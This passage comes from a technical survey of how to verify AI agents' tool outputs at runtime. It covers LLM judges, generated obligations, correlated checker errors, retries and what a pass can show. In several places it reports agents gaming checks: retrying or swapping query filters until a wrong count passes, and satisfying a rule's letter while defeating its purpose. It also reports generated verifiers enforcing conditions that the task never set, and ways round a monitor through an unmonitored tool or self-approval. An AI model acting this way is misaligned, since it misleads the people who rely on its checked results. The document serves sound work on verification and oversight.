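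Reporting each fault class separately also lets readers apply the results to their own services. The overall detection rate for a service is the sum of w × d over all classes, where w is the class's share of the service's faults and d is the rate at which the verifier detects faults in that class. A report should list d as "unknown" for any class the test left out.

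## Can broader or independent checks catch what the obligations miss?

Another kind of check can catch faults that satisfy every obligation, but how many it catches depends on whether it tends to miss the same ones. Suppose 100 tool outputs are wrong, and the obligations and the new check each miss 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the new check misses a fifth of the 20 that the obligations let through, so 4 wrong outputs pass both. If they miss the same 20, all 20 pass both and the new check catches nothing extra.

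The new check misses 20% of faulty outputs in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the check is worth having. Its value also depends on how many faulty outputs it catches among those that passed the obligations, and on how many false alarms it adds, because a harness that acts on a flag from either check acts on the false alarms of both.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read any output and might notice a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) tested this on computer networks in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* In their system, EvidenceNet, several agents change the settings of different routers. EvidenceNet then queries the routers and collects the replies in a dossier. A gate with fixed rules checks that each reply came from the right router, is still current and meets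 the task's success condition. A language model also reviews the dossier, and the system declares the job complete only if both the gate and the model accept it.

The researchers took six correct dossiers and made four altered versions of each. Each altered version had one visible defect:

- an out-of-date snapshot
- output from a command that wasn't on the agreed list
- an observation that a later one contradicted
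- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

All 24 altered dossiers passed the gate, which had no rules for these defects. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, reviewed each dossier three times and also accepted all 24. A small rule-based checker that the researchers had prepared for these four defects rejected all 24. The checker and both models accepted the six correct dossiers.

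A simple program found the defects in the same dossiers, so the models had enough evidence to find them. Dip and colleagues' model judge prevented few wrong answers until it could see the follow-up counts. A model judge therefore needs the relevant evidence, but may fail to use it even when it has it.

The checker's perfect score shows only that rules can catch these four defects, because the researchers wrote the rules to match them.

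The models' detection rate of zero isn't very precise either. If the 24 dossiers were independent trials, the 95% upper bound on a model's detection rate would be about 12%. But there were only four kinds of defect, and counting each kind as one trial raises the bound to about 53%. The repeated reviews showed only that the models were consistent. Both models also come from OpenAI and are weaker than its best, so a stronger model might have noticed more. Zhang, Huang and Qiu call the benefit of the model's review unproven. They suggest testing it on unfamiliar evidence with independent labels, where no exact rule is available.

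### Obligations written for each case

A model can also write the obligations and leave the verdict to a program. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* does this separately for each task:

1. One model breaks the agent's work into claims, ending with the claim that the delivered result does what the task asked.
2. Another lists checkable conditions for each claim. For the final claim, it sees only the task and information about the starting state, so the agent can't redefine success as, say, passing the tests it was given.
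3. A critic looks for a situation in which every condition holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails.
4. Other models choose a test for each condition, run it and review the evidence.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict.

The critic looks for wrong results that the conditions would accept and correct results that they would reject. It is a language model, so it can miss either kind.

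Each condition has a minimum evidence basis, which is either "record" (the record of the agent's tool calls) or "world" (the delivered state). Suppose an agent has to save a sorted list in a file. The record may show that a sorting command reported success, but checking that the file is sorted requires "world" evidence, so the verifier has to open the file. If all the evidence for the final claim comes from the record, the verdict is "unverified" even when every condition holds.

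The researchers first used the system to choose among five recorded attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. On the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, it got credit for 30, while a method that used the same model to score transcripts got credit for 24. Over all 89 tasks, the scores were 80 and 74.

The scoring rule may favor Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counts as a success if any attempt tied for first place passed, and verdicts with a few levels tie more easily than numerical scores. A verifier that ranked every attempt the same would score 36 out of 36.

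The researchers also let an agent consult the verifier while it worked, so that it could correct claims the verifier refuted.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, a subset | 50 | 37 | 45 |

These gains don't depend on ties, but some of the improvement may come from extra work. The verifier made runs take about ten times as long, and on the first two benchmarks the harness sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a certificate. The researchers ran each task only once per condition and list a comparison with equal computing effort as future work.

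Generated checks can find an error that a fixed list misses. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and a matching vector v, so that Av = λv. The benchmark tested correctness on one random matrix of each size and gave the agent's program full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed. The top row of that matrix had entries of about −5.4 × 10²³, and the bottom row had −0.53 and 0.93. Rounding made the program return v = (−1, 0). For this v, the second entry of Av is 0.53, but the second entry of λv is 0.

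The task states the equation, so the verifier's check didn't add a new requirement. The benchmark tested the same equation, but on too few inputs. Generated checks can cover inputs that a benchmark misses, but this example doesn't show that they can find requirements missing from the task description.

Generated checks can also repeat the agent's mistakes. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth by similarity to a query. The agent ranked the documents incorrectly, and the verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, relied on that ranking and accepted the answer. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the verifier withheld full approval. With either model, it accepted a faulty database repair after comparing the result with the agent's own repaired database. It also rejected a correct video program for importing a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

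Checking a single attempt takes tens of minutes, so the method suits finished work or expensive actions better than routine tool calls.

### The cost of stricter checks

The rejected video program is typical of what happens when agents write verifiers. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 222 tasks and asked for programs that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but correct ones.

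Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of the wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of the correct ones. When the programs failed to accept a correct solution, they usually rejected it, but in a few cases they crashed or timed out.

Many of the verifiers that the models wrote rejected every solution to their task. For nine models, these verifiers caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. In each of four batches from GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything. Much of the high rejection rate for wrong solutions therefore comes from verifiers that reject correct solutions too.

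Yin and colleagues read 16 of Astra's faulty verifiers and found that each one rejected correct work because it enforced a condition that wasn't in the task.

| Unjustified check | Verifiers | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only some permitted ways of writing a value | 5 | 35 |
| Rejects tool calls that the user may make | 3 | 27 |
| Leaves an item out of a category | 3 | 27 |
| Omits a permitted read-only tool | 2 | 18 |
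| Forbids permitted changes to source files | 3 | 12 |

In one banking task, for example, an agent had to apply for a credit card and record why an account was closing. Astra's verifier had a list of allowed tools, presumably to prevent unrelated changes, but the list left out a permitted query that only reads the customer's dispute history. The verifier treated this query as an unauthorized change and rejected all nine correct solutions.

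The models had tested their verifiers, but the tests didn't expose these errors. For eight of the 16 verifiers, every correct solution in the tests happened to satisfy the unjustified condition. For the other eight, the agent never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since raising Astra's effort setting changed its overall score by about one point or less.

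The researchers selected these 16 verifiers to explain failures, so the table doesn't show how common each mistake is. The verifiers also judge completed tasks, not individual tool outputs. But the same mistake is easy to make in a runtime verifier, for instance by requiring a price in dollars when the service may also return euros. Yin and colleagues recommend guarding against it by tracing each condition to a stated requirement and testing it on a correct solution that differs in a permitted way. They haven't measured how much this helps.

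Yin and colleagues also found defects in the graders that came with existing benchmarks and dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. They dropped 35 of those 37 because the grader counted skipped tests as passed. If the version of Terminal-Bench used to evaluate *Agent-as-a-Verifier* has the same defect, some of the paper's scores are wrong too.

### Evidence the tools cannot influence

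When the verifier has no evidence against a wrong output, it needs another source of evidence. Reading a record back after writing it is a simple one. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested a more elaborate one.

In Zhang's experiment, four detectors report whether a network connection looks harmless or like an attack, and three can also name the type of attack. A language model reads their reports and gives a verdict. Zhang replaced the reports of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong answer. With one corrupted detector, the accuracy of the two main models fell to between 50% and 72%. The models rarely adopted the wrong answer, but often gave no verdict because the detectors disagreed.

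Zhang then added a check that doesn't use the detectors and instead compares the connection's raw measurements with labelled examples. For each candidate label, it divides the distance to the nearest example with any other label by the distance to the nearest example with that label. A result above 1 supports the candidate. If a connection is 2 units from the nearest harmless example and 6 from the nearest example with any other label, the score for "harmless" is 3.

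This check can act as a fifth voter or test the detectors' claims. In the second design, a program compares the two leading candidates whenever the detectors disagree strongly or the check contradicts them. It picks the one with the higher score if that score is above 1, and otherwise gives no verdict. Zhang also tried having a language model make this final decision. The table shows accuracy when the same detectors stayed corrupted over a block of connections.

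| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the detectors | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reads the detectors' reports | 100% | 72% | 29% | 7% |
| The check is a fifth voter | 100% | 100% | 86% | 53% |
| The check tests claims, and a program decides | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| The check tests claims, and Qwen2.5-7B decides | 100% | 100% | 91% | 87% |
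| The check alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Independent evidence clearly helped, and it helped more when a corrupted majority couldn't outvote it. But the experiment was unusually easy. As the last row shows, the check was right every time, so a user could have ignored the detectors.

Zhang therefore made the check noisy by giving 5% to 30% of its examples a wrong label. Its own accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The better design then depended on how many detectors were corrupted:

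- With none or one corrupted, testing claims was about as inaccurate as the noisy check alone. Even four correct detectors lost to a wrong check. The fifth-voter design stayed at 98% or above because the detectors could outvote it.
- With two or more corrupted, testing claims did better at every noise level. With three corrupted and a model deciding, it reached between 81% and 52%, compared with 27% to 7% for the fifth voter.

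If the tools are usually right, an independent check that is wrong more often than they are can make the system worse. A user therefore has to know roughly how reliable both the tools and the check are before deciding which to trust when they disagree.

Models could also misread a good check. In 307 cases, an earlier version of the system adopted the corrupted label even though the check supported the correct one. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the corrupted label. Given the same scores, the program never adopted a corrupted label.

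Errors in the detectors' reports don't affect the check, but errors in the raw measurements can, and three of the detectors use the same measurements. The experiment used a laboratory dataset from 2017, artificial errors and small language models, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other systems.

### Measuring independence

Two checks may not be independent even if different people or companies made them. Software engineers assumed this kind of independence in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

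In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system without discussing it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

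Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 126, judging by the paper's test statistic. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined at this stage all involved programs from both universities. One fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Some parts of a problem are easier to get wrong, and programmers working separately tend to get the same parts wrong.

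Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper rejects the assumption that versions fail independently only for the one problem it tested, and does not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. The agents used different models and three programming languages, but many made the same error of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

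Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. But voting mostly removed errors peculiar to one program, because the majority is wrong when two members of a group share an error. About a third of the groups failed on at least one input, and those groups failed on about 416 inputs on average.

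Language-model judges also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With an average error correlation of 0.39, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

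More accurate judges can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. When one leading model was paired with one smaller open-weight model, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding weaker judges made a panel's errors more independent, but the three strong judges still had the most accurate majority vote on that test.

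The effect on the example at the start is easy to calculate. If two checks each miss a share p of wrong outputs and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss a share

p² + ρp(1 − p).

For p = 20%, this is 4% when ρ = 0 and 20% when ρ = 1. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found, it would be about 13%, about three times the figure for independent checks.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels. For a runtime verifier, that means running the original check and the extra one on the same injected faults and counting the faults that both miss. Suppose each check misses 40 of 200 faults. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 8 of the same faults. If both miss 26, the joint miss rate is 13% and the extra check catches 14 of the 40 faults that the original one missed.

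Separate results for each class of fault are useful here too. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an average measure of independence can overlook a check whose value lies in a small, identifiable group of cases. In the tumour catalogue, for example, the sum check missed the ignored tumour filter and the "tumour-adjacent" samples, while a list of matching sample identifiers exposed both. The list missed the records lost to a timeout, which the sum check caught. Together, the two checks caught all four faults.

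## What may be inferred when an output passes?

When an output passes a runtime verifier, the obligations listed in the specification held at the time of the check, according to the evidence the verifier examined, provided that the checker and its inputs were sound. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

A pass doesn't show that an obligation held if its check never finished. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a harness for an in-car assistant that tests the assistant's drafts before they take effect. One gate checks for identifiers in a draft's tool calls that no earlier tool result returned. If a gate crashes, the harness carries on as if the gate had found nothing. This keeps a broken check from blocking a good draft, but it also lets a draft pass when one of its checks never finished. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* counts a crash or a timeout as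 a failed check, and a claim with a failed check can't be verified. That rule delays more good work, but a pass then shows that no check crashed or timed out.

A pass often rests on little evidence. SilentGuard's count identity, for example, uses a few numbers collected within seconds from the service itself, and a pass shows only that those numbers were consistent with each other. As with certificates, the user also has to trust the code that prepares the input and runs the check.

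### From a pass to a correct output

Concluding that the output is correct requires a further premise, that no wrong output can satisfy all the obligations. For obligations φ₁ to φₖ, this means

if φ₁, …, φₖ all hold, then the output is correct.

A pass proves that an output is correct only if no incorrect output can pass. A short proof establishes this premise for the greatest-common-divisor checker. The premise is false for the count identity, because a service that misreads a label the same way in every query also passes. Without the premise, a pass makes it more likely that the output is correct but doesn't prove it.

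*Agent-as-a-Verifier* tries to choose obligations that together imply the claim, and its verdict on a finished task reflects how much of the evidence it obtained:

| Verdict | When the system gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every obligation holds on conclusive evidence, and the system tested at least one against the delivered result |
| Supported | The same, but some of the evidence is limited |
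| Partial | No check failed or refuted a required condition, but the system couldn't settle at least one obligation |
| Unverified | A check crashed or timed out, or all the evidence comes from the agent's own record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence contradicts a required condition |

A claim with an empty list of obligations can't be rated "verified". The DualityCert claim that passed with six obligations unknown would be rated "partial" at best under these rules. Even a "verified" rating isn't a proof, because language models choose the obligations and review the evidence, and they can make mistakes at either step.

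### From a correct output to a finished task

A correct output answers the request the agent sent. The task is done only if the agent also made the right request, used the output properly and followed the rules.

Suppose the harness withholds the count of tumour samples that passed quality control. The agent could drop the quality condition and report 150, the true count of all tumour samples. SilentGuard guards against this by accepting a count only if its query has at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. The rule only compares the number of conditions, so an agent can still swap one condition for another. Dip and colleagues report that in the iNaturalist experiment, one model replaced a withheld date filter with a valid filter for the year and gave three wrong answers that way.

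According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a deployment with a correct specification is still unsound if a second tool can achieve the same effect as the one being checked. For instance, a verifier might require approval for every large refund while the agent can issue store credit through an unmonitored tool. The paper also warns about agents that can approve their own actions.

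When an answer depends on several outputs, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* gives each intermediate claim the weakest verdict among the claims it relies on. It exempts the final claim from this rule and tests the delivered result directly, since a flawed argument can still reach a correct result. Such a test isn't always possible, so the reliability of the individual outputs usually matters.

### How often is a passed output wrong?

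If the obligations don't guarantee a correct output, the chance that a passed output is wrong depends on five quantities:

- b, the share of all outputs that are wrong
- q, the share of wrong outputs that belong to anticipated error classes
- d₁, the detection rate for anticipated classes
- d₂, the detection rate for unanticipated classes
- f, the false-alarm rate.

The following values are illustrative. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, half of those errors belong to anticipated classes, the verifier detects 98% of anticipated errors and 20% of the others, and it flags 1.4% of correct outputs. Then 10,000 outputs divide up as follows:

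| | Outputs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,500 | 9,367 |
| Wrong, anticipated class | 250 | 5 |
| Wrong, unanticipated class | 250 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,572 |

Of the 9,572 outputs that pass, 205 (2.1%) are wrong. The verifier has reduced the error rate by a little more than half, from 5% to 2.1%.

In general, the verifier misses a share m of wrong outputs, where

m = q(1 − d₁) + (1 − q)(1 − d₂).

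A share bm of all outputs is therefore wrong and passes, while a share (1 − b)(1 − f) is correct and passes. Dividing the wrong passes by all passes gives

P(wrong | passed) = bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

With the other values unchanged, the result depends heavily on q:

| Share of errors in anticipated classes | Passed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 3.3% |
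| 0% | 4.1% |

A developer who tests only anticipated errors would expect about one in 940 passed outputs to be wrong. If half of the real errors are of kinds the developer did not anticipate, the actual rate is one in 47.

Improving the checks for anticipated errors barely helps at that point. With q at 50%, raising d₁ from 98% to 100% leaves the share of passed outputs that are wrong at 2.1%, while raising d₂ from 20% to 40% reduces it to 1.6%. The false-alarm rate also has little effect on this share, since even a rate of 10% would only raise it to 2.3%. The rate has more effect on how far a flag can be trusted. In the example, the verifier flags 295 wrong outputs and 133 correct ones, so nearly a third of its flags are false alarms.

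The share of passed outputs that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate b. If 1% of all outputs are wrong instead of 5%, only 0.4% of passed outputs are wrong, but if 20% are wrong, 9.4% of passed outputs are. An output that passes the same verifier is therefore much less likely to be wrong if it comes from a well-documented service than from one with misleading documentation.

The illustrative detection rate for unanticipated errors is close to the 22% that Panthi and Abdelfattah measured on plausible-looking corrupted text, and the illustrative false-alarm rate is close to their 1.39%. The 98% resembles SilentGuard's performance on its target faults. No verifier in these studies had all three rates, so the results show how the quantities interact and aren't an estimate for any real system.

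The base rate is hard to measure. In principle, a user can work it out from the share r of all outputs that the verifier flags. Since r = bd + (1 − b)f, where d is the overall detection rate,

b = (r − f) / (d − f).

But Panthi and Abdelfattah's verifier flagged 0.80% of recorded public replies, less than its false-alarm rate on the benchmark. The formula then gives an impossible negative base rate, so the false-alarm rate, at least, doesn't carry over from the benchmark to that traffic. The share q is even harder to measure, because that requires a sample of real errors found without the verifier's help.

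Small error rates add up over a task. If 2.1% of passed outputs are wrong and the errors are independent, 20 passed outputs contain at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰ ≈ 35%.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because one misleading page of documentation can cause errors in every call to a service. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer tasks, but the affected tasks contain more errors on average.

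### Trying again until something passes

An agent will often try again when its result fails a check, which makes sense if the fault is temporary. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sends every call twice and keeps the second reply. On ToolMaze, the harness raised task completion from 39.9% to 60.4% when a fault affected only the first call to a tool, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% when the fault affected every call. It also repeated actions such as bookings and payments about 2.4 times per run.

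If the fault persists, an agent may try something else, such as a different query. Suppose that every alternative gives a wrong output, and that each of these passes the verifier 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N alternatives passes is 1 − 0.95ᴺ:

| Alternatives tried | Chance of accepting a wrong output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 56% |
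| 32 | 81% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a more general formula. Let each attempt be correct with probability p, and let the verifier accept correct attempts with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. (Here f is the chance that a wrong output passes, not the false-alarm rate.) Any one attempt passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After up to N attempts, the probability of having accepted a correct one is

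(τp / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it grows with N. The fraction τp/s is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. More attempts at a task therefore make acceptance more likely without changing the chance that an accepted answer is correct. If the fault makes p zero, every accepted answer is wrong, and the formula for wrong acceptances reduces to the one behind the table.

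Over a mix of tasks, though, retries make a pass less reliable. Suppose 90% of requests reach a working service and get a correct output that passes at once, while the other 10% meet the persistent fault above. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 0.6% if the agent tries once and 5.9% if it tries up to 16 times. In this simplified example, any output that passes after an earlier failure is wrong, so the number of attempts is more informative to the user than the pass.

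Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks where models kept writing programs until one passed a set of unit tests. Problems that took many attempts tended to be harder and so produced more wrong programs that passed. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing time. For weak models, it could be zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one.

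*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check on one answer from checking new answers. Repeating the Freivalds test on one wrong matrix product soon exposes the error. But if a faulty tool returns 20 different wrong products, each with a 1/2 chance of passing a single test, at least one will almost certainly pass.

Repeating a check helps less when the verdicts are correlated, as those of language models are. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote of several judge calls can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. This happens when voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, which it did on those mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

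Agents also search for a passing result without being told to. This caused about half of the open-weight models' wrong answers under Enforce, the SilentGuard variant that leaves the failed count visible. Under Enforce, 33.9% of the three GPT-5.6 models' answers were wrong, compared with 8.8% for the open-weight models. Under SilentGuard, only 0.5% of the GPT-5.6 models' answers were wrong. Dip and colleagues couldn't examine the GPT-5.6 logs, so it isn't known whether those models failed in the same way. Auto-repair, in which the harness searches instead of the agent, marked 49 wrong counts as "verified".

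A harness can limit the problem by capping the number of attempts and checking that the query that finally passed still matches the original question.

### When no check finds a fault

It is tempting to treat everything that passed as correct. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, treats it as a residual, meaning the cases about which the checks found nothing. The study looks at whole runs of an agent, not single tool outputs, but the reasoning carries over. It uses 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, with four runs for each of 114 tasks. Huang applied four methods in turn:

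| Method added | What it tests | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's grader | The final state and the required actions | 231 |
| A rule checker | 19 rules from the company's policy and workflow | 391 |
| A support check | Whether two kinds of claim or action rest on something the agent had read | 401 |
| An early-warning monitor | Patterns associated with failed runs | 407 |

Each method flagged runs that all the earlier ones had missed, which is a reason to expect a fifth method to find more. The lack of flags on the remaining 49 runs isn't evidence that they complied, because the four methods flag only the failures they check for.

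The figure of 49 unflagged runs could be misleading, because Huang left out a written formatting rule that forbids combining text and a tool call in one message. The agent broke that rule in 452 of the 456 runs, so it must have broken it in at least 45 of the 49, though the rule may be trivial.

A rule with no observed violations has a similar limit. For example, the agent never broke the rule of one tool call per message. Huang treats the 114 tasks as independent trials and uses the zero-miss bound for fault injection to put the violation rate below 2.6% with 95% confidence. Treating all 456 runs as independent would lower the bound to 0.66%, which is too optimistic.

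Even a valid bound applies only to the rule as written. Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling extra data, and the agent never broke it in 181 applicable runs. In one run, the agent checked twice, found that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, and said that plenty was left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for two dollars, which satisfied the rule but defeated its purpose.

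Good results on one kind of failure don't limit another kind either. If u is an upper bound on the probability that a task fails, and v is an upper bound on the probability that a run breaks a rule but still gets a passing grade, then

P(a run breaks a rule) ≤ u + v.

If v is unknown, an agent with a perfect success rate could still break rules in any share of its runs. In 30 runs, the agent restored a customer's phone line after reading that the contract had ended, which the policy forbids. The grader passed 22 of those runs. Likewise, when a runtime verifier flags few outputs, the share that are wrong could still be any size.

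Huang records each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed for a named system. A gate that blocks forbidden restorations would have stopped all 30, so Huang counts that requirement as established for a system with the gate and unmet for the system without it.

### A model statement

The same kind of record works for a single tool output. Suppose the tumour catalogue returns 60 and a verifier with SilentGuard's count check accepts it. The request and times below are invented, but the test results come from SilentGuard.

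| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Request and output | How many samples are tumours and passed quality control? The service returned 60. |
| Obligations that held | Both filter names are on the service's published list. Among tumour samples, 60 passed + 90 failed = 150. Among samples that passed, 60 tumours + 180 others = 240. |
| Obligations left unsettled | None. Every check finished. |
| Not checked | Whether the service matches labels exactly, whether the labels are right, and whether the same records are missing from every reply |
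| Evidence and time | Five replies from the catalogue service, 7 October 2026, 14:02:10 to 14:02:12 UTC. No outside source. |
| Attempts | One. The verifier rejected no earlier result. |
| Error classes tested | On a simulated catalogue, the check caught all 174 wrong counts from its six target faults. On five later kinds, it caught all 64 from timeouts, skipped ties and a faulty index, 15 of 36 from double counting, and none of 32 from word-stem matching. |
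| Error classes not tested | Out-of-date copies of the catalogue and samples recorded under the wrong label |
| Conclusion | The service's replies were consistent with each other. The count may still be wrong. |

The harness should log the full statement, but it could show the user a shorter one: "The catalogue lists 60 tumour samples that passed quality control. Its totals were consistent at 14:02 UTC on 7 October 2026, but the labels haven't been checked against another source."
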